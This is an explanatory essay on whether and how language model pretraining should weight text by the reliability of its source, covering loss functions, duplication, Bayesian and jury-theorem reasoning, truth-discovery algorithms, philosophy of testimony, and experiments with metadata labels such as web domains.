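# Should language models weight training text by the reliability of its source, and who decides what is reliable?

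## What does it mean to weight training text by its source?

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. The first and largest stage of this learning is called pretraining, and the text used for it, most of it from the web, is the pretraining corpus. The corpus includes journal articles, forum arguments, advertising, public records, fiction and spam. Source weighting is any procedure that lets the origin of a text (the outlet, website, institution or author behind it) change how much the text affects what the model believes. Saying that a model "believes" a claim is shorthand for saying that it gives the claim as its answer to a plain question and relies on it when answering related ones.

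In an invented example, researchers report in a medical journal that a common painkiller raises the risk of a rare heart condition by about a tenth. A health ministry states on its website that it knows of no increase. A blogger writes that the drug doubles the risk, and ninety-nine other blogs copy the post. What should a model trained on all 102 pages output when asked about the risk?

Ordinary training includes none of the checks a careful person would make. That person would first set aside the ninety-nine copies. Blogs can be right, but the people who copied this post examined no patients, so their copies add no evidence to the original. For the three remaining claims, the person would ask when the ministry last revised its page, whether the journal result rests on one study, and where the blogger got the figure. They would probably settle on a small increase or none, rather than a doubling.

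### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a corpus that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

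Suppose a share *q* of the pages about the painkiller continue with the doubling claim, and nothing earlier on a page shows what kind of page it is. If the model gives that claim a probability *p*, its average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If 100 of 102 pages make the claim, the penalty is lowest at a probability of about 98%, whether or not the drug really doubles the risk.

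The corpus that sets these frequencies "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Models that learn to predict human text are therefore likely to repeat the false claims that humans often make. *TruthfulQA* (2021) was an early test of this, using questions on which people often hold false beliefs. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of misleading behaviour in AI systems, cites an example from that test, the idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis.

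Prediction has some connection to truth, because a model predicts better if it can identify what sort of text it is continuing. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a toy version of this. Each text contains two statements. In some texts both are true, and in the others both are random picks from a fixed set of answers. If half the texts are truthful and there are ten possible answers, a model that ignores the first statement should give the true second answer a probability of 55%. For a model that has learned the facts, the best forecast rises to about 92% when the first statement is correct and falls to 10% when it is wrong. Next-token training therefore rewards keeping track of which texts are truthful, but in untruthful texts it gives the lowest penalty to a model that continues in the same untruthful way.

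In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from matching frequencies alone. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, this advantage disappeared in all but one of the set-ups, and in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. When the false rule was also the more common one, the model usually ranked the false answer above the true one, in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule and in 90% when 80% did.

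Krestnikov concludes that the training objective contains no inherent "truth compass", at least in these settings, and makes no claim about commercial systems, which are far larger and learn from much messier text. Still, the pattern fits the painkiller case well. If a hundred bloggers each got the figure wrong in their own way, their errors would partly cancel out, but not if they all copied the same wrong figure.

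No weighting of sources could remove every error a model makes. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. Source weighting bears instead on the falsehoods that a model learns from its training text.

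### Training without weights favours volume

A developer who treats every document alike to avoid judging sources still weights each claim by how often it appears. On the web, that depends a good deal on how easy a page is to copy and how many sites carry it. There are too many pages for anyone to correct for this by reading them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive from which many corpora start, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was adding 3 to 5 billion a month.

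Developers remove duplicates, which would eliminate most of the ninety-nine word-for-word copies of the blog post. Rewritten copies are harder to catch. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning web data, reports that clusters of redundant pages can contain hundreds of thousands of documents even after a pass that removes overlapping text. Some are template pages, such as tax calculators that differ only in the jurisdiction, and others are versions of the same page from different dates.

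Models also memorize text from altered copies. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted passages in training data and measured how well the model had memorized them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.59 for a single copy, 0.90 for ten exact copies, and 0.68 for ten copies with roughly a third of their tokens swapped for others. Rewording may matter less in more capable models, since *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that, as capability increases, differently worded documents with the same meaning push the parameters in the same direction, much as exact duplicates do. Earlier work that *Merlin* (2026) summarizes found that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from ten copies to a hundred adds about as much as going from one to ten.

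Some developers deliberately leave some repetition in their training data. According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), many pipelines stop short of full deduplication so that documents common on the web keep some extra weight. The xGen-small developers' own tests suggested that such documents are often better, although they concede that published evidence is limited. If many people independently chose to republish a page and it stayed up for years, that is some evidence of its quality. But a raw count of copies is the same whether a hundred people checked a claim or one person's post spread.

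### Reliability and its stand-ins

Ideally, the weight would depend on a source's reliability, meaning how often its factual claims on a given subject are true. Nobody can see this directly on a web page, so developers and models use features that are easier to observe.

A language model can favor some training text over other text because of how it is written. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) made up biographies for 1,000 fictional people, gave each person conflicting facts in different styles of writing, and trained an existing model further on the result. For example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in a newspaper-style biography, but in a misspelled one she was born in Tokyo and went to Minnesota for her "hiyer edukashun". After training, the model gave newspaper-style facts a higher probability than novel-style ones in 64% of comparisons, and well-spelled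 facts a higher probability than badly spelled ones in about 60%. All the facts were invented, so the style of a biography carried no information about its truth.

OpenAI used popularity to select training data as early as 2019, when it trained GPT-2 on web pages that had been shared on the forum site Reddit with at least three upvotes. Held's Stanford lecture slides, *Data, Data, and Data*, present these upvotes as a human signal of quality. Three upvotes show that a few people liked the link, but they may have liked it because the page was right, because it was funny, or because it made their opponents look stupid.

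A source's prestige is how highly others regard it, and a prestigious source can be less accurate than an obscure one. For example, a famous university's press office might announce a cure based on a small study in mice, while members of a little-known county naturalists' club might have recorded flowering dates correctly for sixty years.

A source is official because of the office behind it, whether or not people respect it. The ministry in the painkiller example may have the legal power to decide what the drug's label says, but that power does not make the sentence on its web page any truer. If its staff last revised the page before the journal study came out, the page is official but out of date.

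Even a perfect measure of reliability would need more than one number per source, because a source can be more reliable on some subjects than on others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) describe a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The experiment measured whom people believed, not who was right. But the participants' judgment was reasonable, since one person who knows a subject can be a better guide to it than a large institution. *Pravda* might still have been the better guide to the wording of a Soviet decree.

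### Where the source can make a difference

Albalak and colleagues describe one common kind of data selection as a function that gives each document a whole number. Zero removes the document, one keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. A document's source can affect that number, and can also matter before a developer assigns the number and long afterwards.

Weighting begins with collection, because crawlers visit some sites and miss others, and more and more site owners block the crawlers that gather text for AI. Filtering then removes documents that a rule or a classifier marks as poor. Sampling sets how often the model trains on the remaining documents, so it might go through an encyclopedia three times and a forum once. Labels put information about the source, such as the web domain, before the text so that the model can connect the two. The model also learns to favour some sources during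 training. In a further experiment by Li and colleagues, it came to favour claims from invented newspapers when most of the training text supported those newspapers' other claims. Finally, a retrieval system fetches documents for the model to read when it answers.

The conflict between a claim's source and how often it appears is also easiest to observe in retrieval. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 openly downloadable models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organizations, crediting each table to an invented source. Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private persons and social media accounts. They also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations. But when the researchers showed the social media table twice under the same account name, all 13 models switched to the repeated claim. When they instead credited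 a single copy of the table to two accounts, adding a source without repeating the claim, the models mostly still preferred the government's table.

A model told to ignore an unreliable source may still use it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, was told to write summaries from two texts and disregard the unreliable one. Text from Reddit still influenced 60% to 79% of its summaries, depending on which reputable source it was paired with.

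### Whether weighting helps, and who may decide

Developers can test whether source weighting makes a model's answers more accurate by training one model with weights and another without, then comparing how many checkable questions each answers correctly. Good test scores do not establish who has the right to define reliability. Even if a company found weights that raised accuracy on every available test, a reader in another country or political party could still ask why that company's staff should decide which newspapers count as reliable. A body with the right to choose the weights might also choose ones that make the model less accurate.

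The two matters are connected, because somebody has to write the answer key. This is mostly harmless for arithmetic and birth dates. In the painkiller example, though, whoever writes the key has already chosen between the journal, the ministry and the blog. Albalak and colleagues call "high-quality" text an ambiguous target for selection, and they observe that knowledge of how to select data well is concentrated in a few organizations, many of which do not publish their methods. Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend any ranking of sources because, they argue, no perfect ranking exists apart from context. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but they add that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view that obscures theirs.

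We can study accuracy separately from the politics by assuming that everyone knows how often each source is right, and then asking how much a reader should rely on it.

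## When does weighting sources bring a reader closer to the truth?

Suppose a reader has a yes-or-no question and knows that a source answers such questions correctly with probability *r*. The source will answer yes with probability *r* if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − *r* if it is no. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by the ratio of these probabilities, *r*/(1 − *r*), if the source answers yes, and divides by it if the source answers no.

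A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. A source that is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged, so the reader can ignore it.

Suppose one source with *r* = 0.9 says yes, three with *r* = 0.6 say no, and the reader started at even odds. The odds of yes become 9/(1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.67 to 1, which is a probability of 73% even though most of the sources said no. With ten dissenters, the reader divides by 1.5 ten times and the probability falls to 13.5%. But if nine of the ten copied the tenth, the reader should divide only once, and the probability is 86%. The sources' reliability is the same in both cases with ten dissenters, so the difference comes entirely from whether they made their mistakes independently.

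The formula also assumes that a source is equally reliable whichever answer is true. Suppose a health ministry declares every drug free of heart risks. If nine drugs in ten are free of them, the ministry is right 90% of the time. But its statement about the painkiller should not change the reader's odds, because the ministry would have said the same about a dangerous drug.

### Counting votes and weighing them

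In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out the case for simply counting votes. Suppose every member of a group is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent. Then, by Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

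Equal votes waste information when sources differ in reliability. If one source is right with probability *r* = 0.9 and four others with *r* = 0.6, all independently, a simple majority of the five is right 79% of the time. The best weights are proportional to the logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*), which gives the strong source about 5.4 times the weight of each weak one. That is more than the four weak sources combined, so the strong source decides every vote and the reader is right 90% of the time.

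This gain depends on the reader having the right value of *r*. If the supposedly strong source is no better than the other four, a reader who follows it is right 60% of the time, while a simple majority would be right 68% of the time. In this example, treating the source as 90% reliable beats a simple majority only if its true reliability is above about 73%.

Small misjudgements can matter too, because the reader multiplies them together. If the ten independent dissenters in the first example are right 55% of the time rather than 60%, the probability of yes is 55% rather than 13.5%. Near the top of the scale, moving *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the multiplier from 9 to 99, so it takes twelve independent dissenters with *r* = 0.6, rather than six, to outweigh the source. A few examples are rarely enough to tell a 90% reliable source from a 99% reliable one, since the 90% source has about a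 one in three chance of getting ten claims in a row right.

### What makes sources independent

Two newspapers can make the same mistake without copying each other if both relied on the same press release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes. They include shared evidence, a shared method, and even noise or heat in the room where people decide. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing each other's votes, but the same lying witness can still mislead them all.

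Common causes limit how much accuracy a majority can gain from adding sources. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the shared evidence is misleading. Each source is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the example for Condorcet's theorem. But a majority of a very large group will be right on only about 75% of questions, because adding sources makes the wrong answer more likely to win when the evidence is misleading. For this sort of reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, though it defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

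In the extreme case, one source copies another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, worked out how much a follower's agreement adds to the evidence for a leader's claim. Once a reader has taken the leader's claim into account, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the chance that the follower would repeat it if it were true, divided by the chance that the follower would repeat it if it were false. A blind follower would repeat it either way, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a blogger who repeats 80% of a guru's true claims and 80% of the false ones. But if the blogger checks first and repeats 80% of the true claims and only 40% of the false ones, the repetition doubles the odds, even though the blogger did no original research.

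David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions does not hold in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle certainly becomes more complicated when the reader does not know how reliable the leader is, because people who copy without checking may still have chosen carefully whom to copy. If they did, the number of followers is some evidence of the leader's reliability.

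The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that a reader should assume sources are independent until there is evidence that they are not, as a general rule for factors about which we know nothing. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Goldman's caution seems like the better default on the web, where text is easy to copy.

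When sources are independent, their agreement can be surprisingly strong evidence. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) gives a general account of how a reader should combine the independence and reliability of sources with the plausibility and coherence of what they report. Their chapter *Testimony* (2003) describes "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses ends up more credible than a more plausible one.

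For example, suppose two witnesses view a police line-up, and each has a 50% chance of recognizing the culprit and otherwise guesses at random. If there are two suspects and both witnesses pick the same one, the probability that this suspect is guilty is 90%. With a hundred suspects it is 99%, even though each suspect's initial chance of being guilty was 1% rather than 50%, because two guessers would seldom pick the same person out of a hundred. If the second witness only repeated the first, though, the probability drops to 75% with two suspects and about 50% with a hundred.

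Going from two possible answers to many can therefore change which answer is most likely to be right. In the earlier example, a source with *r* = 0.9 faces three independent dissenters with *r* = 0.6, and the probability that the stronger source is right is 73% when there is only one possible wrong answer. If there are ten, all equally likely to attract an error, and the dissenters agree on one rival answer, that probability falls to under 3%. If two of the dissenters copied the third, it is 79%.

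### Estimating reliability without a rater

So far the reader has known each source's reliability, *r*. Truth-discovery algorithms are designed to estimate it from how sources agree with one another, without a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The method is deliberately circular, since it rates sources as reliable if their claims are true and treats claims as probably true if reliable sources make them.

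Suppose three almanacs, A, B and C, answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. They all agree on five. On four questions A and B agree against C, and on the last one A and C agree against B. A simple version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Give every almanac the same starting reliability, such as 0.8.
2. Use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each answer. Unanimous answers get about 98%, and answers with two almanacs out of three behind them get 80%.
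3. Set each almanac's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave. A now has 0.89, B has 0.83 and C has 0.65.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new figures, and stop when they settle. After the second round, A has 0.95, B has 0.90 and C has 0.59.

The procedure uses only the answers. If A and B had taken theirs from the same faulty table, it would have produced the same figures and rated C lower, even though C was right.

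Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied this idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs, called extractors, that turn text into simple facts such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Extractors make far more mistakes than websites do, so a simple count of errors would attribute many of the software's mistakes to the sites. In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it, but five extractors of mixed quality produce twelve readings for each country. The method therefore also estimates, in every round, how good each extractor is and whether each page actually makes the claim.

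In a simulation with ten sources that were each right 70% of the time, the method estimated the sources' accuracy about as well when the researchers added more extractors. An older method that did not separate the sources' errors from the extractors' errors got worse. The researchers also ran the method on 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages.

To check the scores, they picked 100 websites at random from those that scored above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, meaning that at least nine of the ten facts were correct, correctly extracted and relevant to the site's subject, and the facts were not trivial. Twelve sites failed because their facts were mostly trivial, such as a Hindi film site's statement that its films are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's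 standing based on links from other pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness.

This is good evidence that software can partly distinguish accuracy from popularity. The method worked better when Dong and colleagues set the starting values by comparing sources with Freebase, a public database of facts. The average squared error of its probabilities for individual facts then fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied part of the answer key for this test, so the comparison may overstate the improvement. The researchers also treated websites as independent, though they acknowledged that some sites take their data from others and that nobody had yet managed to detect copying among billions of sources.

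A retrieval system can use such estimates when it answers questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, RA-RAG. Before anyone uses the system, a language model answers a set of factual questions from each source's documents separately, or replies that it does not know. The system discards answers that the documents do not support and groups together answers that mean the same thing. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the answer with the most total weight wins. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions for which it has no answer left. The system turns these shares into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

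One of the questions was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would come back. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, one with 0.89 gave November 2017, and three gave no date. An unweighted vote would result in 2018, but the weighted vote results in the correct answer, 2017.

Most of the tests used simulated sources. The researchers generated true and false documents for questions from three public question sets and distributed them among sources with an average reliability of about 0.6. RA-RAG gave more correct answers than simple majority voting or ordinary retrieval, and came close to a version given the true reliabilities. In a harsher test with nine sources, the good ones were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 10%. Majority voting got sharply worse once there were more than four bad sources, while RA-RAG was much more robust.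 A method that starts from equal votes would probably fail if most sources were bad and those sources all gave the same false answer.

In a test with 1,000 simulated sources, the system consulted only the four most reliable ones that had relevant information. It answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 78% when it consulted all of them, and processed 99% less text. When it chose the four most reliable sources without checking relevance, it answered 69% correctly.

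Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimation step on three real sources, using Google News articles to check each claim. For one politician, the method estimated a reliability of 0.175, compared with 0.165 based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For a second politician, the figures were 0.539 and 0.606. For an X account that posts breaking news, the method estimated 0.660, compared with 0.738 when the researchers checked the claims by hand. The estimates are close, but PolitiFact chooses claims that seem to need checking, so its figures do not describe everything the politicians say. News coverage of those claims may also include fact-checkers' verdicts, in which case the method partly relied on raters. The researchers expect it to work poorly on specialized subjects, which few other sources cover, and when someone hacks a reliable account.

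### Does trust need independent grounds?

An algorithm has to give some starting value to a source it has no information about, and people face a similar choice with strangers. Philosophers disagree about whether we need a reason to trust testimony, their term for what we learn from other people's word. The dispute goes back to the eighteenth century. In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argues that we trust testimony because experience has taught us that reports usually fit the facts. He also writes that no species of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018).

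Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*). Non-reductionists follow Thomas Reid (*Inquiry into the Human Mind*, 1764) and hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Reid thought that people naturally tend both to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge defends a modern version of this view in "Content Preservation" (1993).

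The best-known objection to reductionism is that nobody could do the checking. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that if you confirm Alice's word by asking Bill, you need someone to vouch for Bill, and you either return to Alice or need an endless line of witnesses. No one has time to verify much history or medicine in person. Small children have checked almost nothing, yet they seem to learn well from their parents. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions in an unfamiliar city seems entitled to believe the answer.

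Non-reductionists hold that we may believe anyone we have no reason to doubt. This would allow us to believe an anonymous blogger on a website picked at random, which strikes many philosophers as gullible. Elizabeth Fricker, who made this objection, holds that adults, unlike young children, need grounds for trusting the particular speaker on the particular occasion. She also objects to asking whether testimony "in general" is reliable, since people are much better guides to their own taste in music than to politics.

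The dispute is about justification rather than probabilities, but we can translate it roughly into the formula. A strict reductionist starts a stranger at *r* = 0.5, where the stranger's word changes nothing, and raises the figure as evidence comes in. A non-reductionist starts somewhat higher. The choice hardly matters for a single stranger. But if we give each of the ninety-nine blogs that copied the painkiller post an *r* of 0.55 and treat them as independent, together they multiply the odds by more than 400 million. Goldman makes the general point that if every bare assertion deserves some credence, the number of people asserting a claim carries great weight.

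Reid's case is weakest on the web, because it rests on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and much web text comes from advertisers, spammers and software. Someone who trusts unknown websites by default should at least not assume that they are independent of one another. Truth-discovery algorithms deliberately reason in Coady's circle. This produces useful results when sources have independent access to the facts, and the Freebase result suggests that it works better when somebody has checked a few of the facts from outside.

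### How a novice can choose between experts

Default trust does not help when two experts contradict each other, because the listener cannot believe both. Goldman asks how a novice, someone with no usable opinions on the subject, could reasonably trust one over the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties and credentials indicate about their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

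Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot tell whether the technical premises are true. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. But a polished speaker or a well-written web page can give the same impression.

A source's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gives a reader reason to discount favourable company-funded reports, since a company-funded study would probably have been favourable in any case. It does not show which reports were wrong, and companies may have sponsored more promising drugs.

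Goldman follows the Bayesian argument that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He writes that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not conclude that a novice should side with the creationists, partly because he thinks they depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, though it is puzzling how someone who knows nothing about a subject can tell who has been right about it. He answers that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but easily able to check it at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault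 can see that the car now starts. Experts who repeatedly pass such tests earn trust on questions the novice cannot check, and they can vouch for others they have trained or assessed.

Goldman points out that a juror cannot look up the track records of the witnesses in a trial. An AI developer has more time, and could score sources on thousands of old claims that later events have settled. The painkiller question would be hard to add to that list, because nobody can directly observe that a drug has raised the risk of a rare heart condition by a tenth. Settling it would take another large study, and the novice would then have to decide whether to trust the people who ran that study.

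## How does a text's source come to affect what a model believes?

Once a developer has scored its sources by one of these methods, it can exclude documents from poor sources, train on good sources more often, or multiply each document's loss by a weight. These all change how much a text counts in training. The developer can also label each document with its source, which gives the model information about the text rather than changing how much it counts.

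### Exclusion, sampling and loss weights

If the developer excludes the hundred blog pages in the painkiller example, only the journal article and the ministry's statement remain. The training text then no longer contains the claim that the drug doubles the risk, so the model is unlikely to repeat it. But if a worried patient asks where the doubling figure comes from, the model can't explain that it began on one blog and spread by copying, and it may not identify the figure as wrong. Excluding a whole site also removes any accurate information on it.

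Sampling can make the claim rarer without removing it. If the developer trains on only one blog page in a hundred, the three claims appear about equally often, and the model minimizes its penalty by giving the doubling claim a probability of about 33%, down from 98%. The developer could instead keep all the blogs and repeat the journal article fifty times, which would lower that probability to 66%, but heavy repetition also leads a model to memorize a text's wording.

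Loss weights achieve a similar balance without dropping or repeating anything. Ordinary training adds up the penalties for all the documents. With loss weights, the total becomes

*L* = *w*₁ℓ₁ + *w*₂ℓ₂ + … + *w*ₙℓₙ

where ℓ₁ is the first document's ordinary penalty (the sum of −log *p* over its tokens) and *w*₁ is the weight of its source, and so on for all *n* documents. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 teaches the model nothing from a document, just as exclusion does. A weight of 0.01 on each blog page gives the same balance as training on one blog page in a hundred. The model still has to process all hundred pages, which costs more computing time, but it learns a little from each of them rather than a lot from one.

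Weights of this kind cannot fully reproduce Bayes' rule, because they add up, while the rule multiplies the odds from independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts one that is right 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the stronger source's claim a probability of 86%, and the developer can match this by giving that source six times the weight of the other. But if ten independent weaker sources contradict it, as in the earlier example, the same weights give the stronger source's claim a probability of 37.5%, while Bayes' rule gives it 13.5%. And if only one source in the corpus covers a subject, its weight hardly matters. A low weight may slow learning, but a model still gets the lowest penalty by repeating whatever the source claims, even if the source is usually wrong.

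### Web addresses as labels

Source labels let the model learn a different prediction for each source. After a label for one of the blogs, the best prediction is that the risk doubles, and after the journal's label, that it rises by about a tenth. The model still learns that certain blogs published the false claim, so it could tell the worried patient where the figure came from.

This does not determine which claim the model will give as its own answer, since most people ask questions without naming a source. Suppose the developer leaves the labels off a random tenth of the pages so that the model can also handle unlabelled text. About 98% of the unlabelled pages on the painkiller will still report a doubled risk, so training still teaches the model to predict that claim when there is no label. Labels improve the answer to a question that names no source only if the model has also learned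 to rely more on some sources than on others.

Training with labels of this kind is called metadata conditioning. A 2019 model called CTRL used source domains as codes for steering its output. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, introduced a version called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, they put the web domain before each document but did not train the model to predict the domain, because doing so slightly hurt its results in early tests. For the last 10%, the cooldown, they left the domains out so that the model would learn to work without them.

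The cooldown was necessary. A model that saw domains throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten standard tests that left them out, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model and 56.7 for MeCo. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's average, so MeCo used a third less data. MeCo also helped in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three corpora, although the researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

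MeCo worked just as well when the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, which showed the model which pages came from the same site without naming the site. It worked almost as well with short topic descriptions written by another language model. So its benefit probably doesn't depend on the model learning which websites have a good reputation. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may learn to prioritize groups of documents that prove useful, or it may organize the corpus better without learning which groups are good. They do not know which is correct, and only the first would be a kind of source weighting.

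Labels also affected the model's answers when the researchers put them before a question. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model got 60.9% right when given the domain of the trivia site Fact Monster, 54.7% with no domain, and 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented domains that suited each test, such as one for a "fact quiz master", also raised the average over all ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2. The model had evidently connected some kinds of names with some kinds of text. This is useful for steering it, but it also means that a name can affect its answers even when the source has no record of reliability.

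### Which labels help, and when

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of labels on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on educational web pages. With full web addresses as labels, a model matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion tokens after just 60 billion. Labels for topic and format did not speed up learning, and neither did quality scores, which rated each page's educational value in whole numbers. A model given both addresses and quality scores finished with an average score of 46.1, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 46.7. The researchers also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement, perhaps because they used different data, models and testing software.

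The quality scores may have been too coarse. They ran from 0 to 5, but the dataset included only pages that scored at least 3, so the label could take only three values. A follow-up that November, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), kept one decimal place of each score. The model trained with these finer scores matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens, as did the model trained with addresses. After the full 100 billion, it averaged 47.3, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model and 47.7 for the one with addresses. Using both labels helped early in training, but by the end the model was no better than one trained without labels.

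These scores are a weak stand-in for reliability because they came from a program trained to copy a language model's ratings of how educational a page was. A clear lesson on a mistaken theory could score higher than a correct but badly written forum post.

Labels can also make a model worse at handling short, unlabelled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial grammars, sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. Each text followed one of 32 grammars, and half of the training texts had a label identifying the grammar. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled text and checked whether its continuation followed the rules.

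Given five tokens to start from, models trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, and those trained with full labels never did. With ten tokens the figures were 83% and 74%, and with 25 they were about equal. Each grammar combined five choices between two sets of rules. Models whose labels gave three of those choices succeeded only 7% of the time with five tokens but 88% with ten, while models whose labels gave just one did about as well as the unlabelled models at both lengths. Models that can get the grammar from a label seem to learn less well how to work it out from a few tokens.

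Tests on real web text show a milder version of this. In Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's comparison of label types, labelling text with its web address raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it contained just the question. That is a concern for source weighting, since people often ask chatbots short questions without examples. The grammar experiment probably exaggerates the harm, though, because an English sentence reveals much more about its subject than five symbols from an artificial grammar do.

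These experiments measured how much data a model needed and how well it answered questions on subjects such as school science and common sense, not whether it came to believe the more reliable source. The closest test was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions and was one of the ten tests in the MeCo experiments. MeCo raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.3 points, but training an ordinary model on more data raised it by 2.6. To test belief directly, researchers would need to train a model on sources with different track records and then see which source's new claims it relied on.

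### Can a model learn whom to trust?

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of whether a model internalizes some statements more than others, meaning that it treats them as true when it answers related questions. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and wrote six questions about each person. The training text also contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for the source and "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra.

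A model with 2.8 billion parameters went through two stages of training. In the first, it saw definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags and nothing to show which were right. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Since the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from what the model learned in the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how much to learn from each tag without being trained to.

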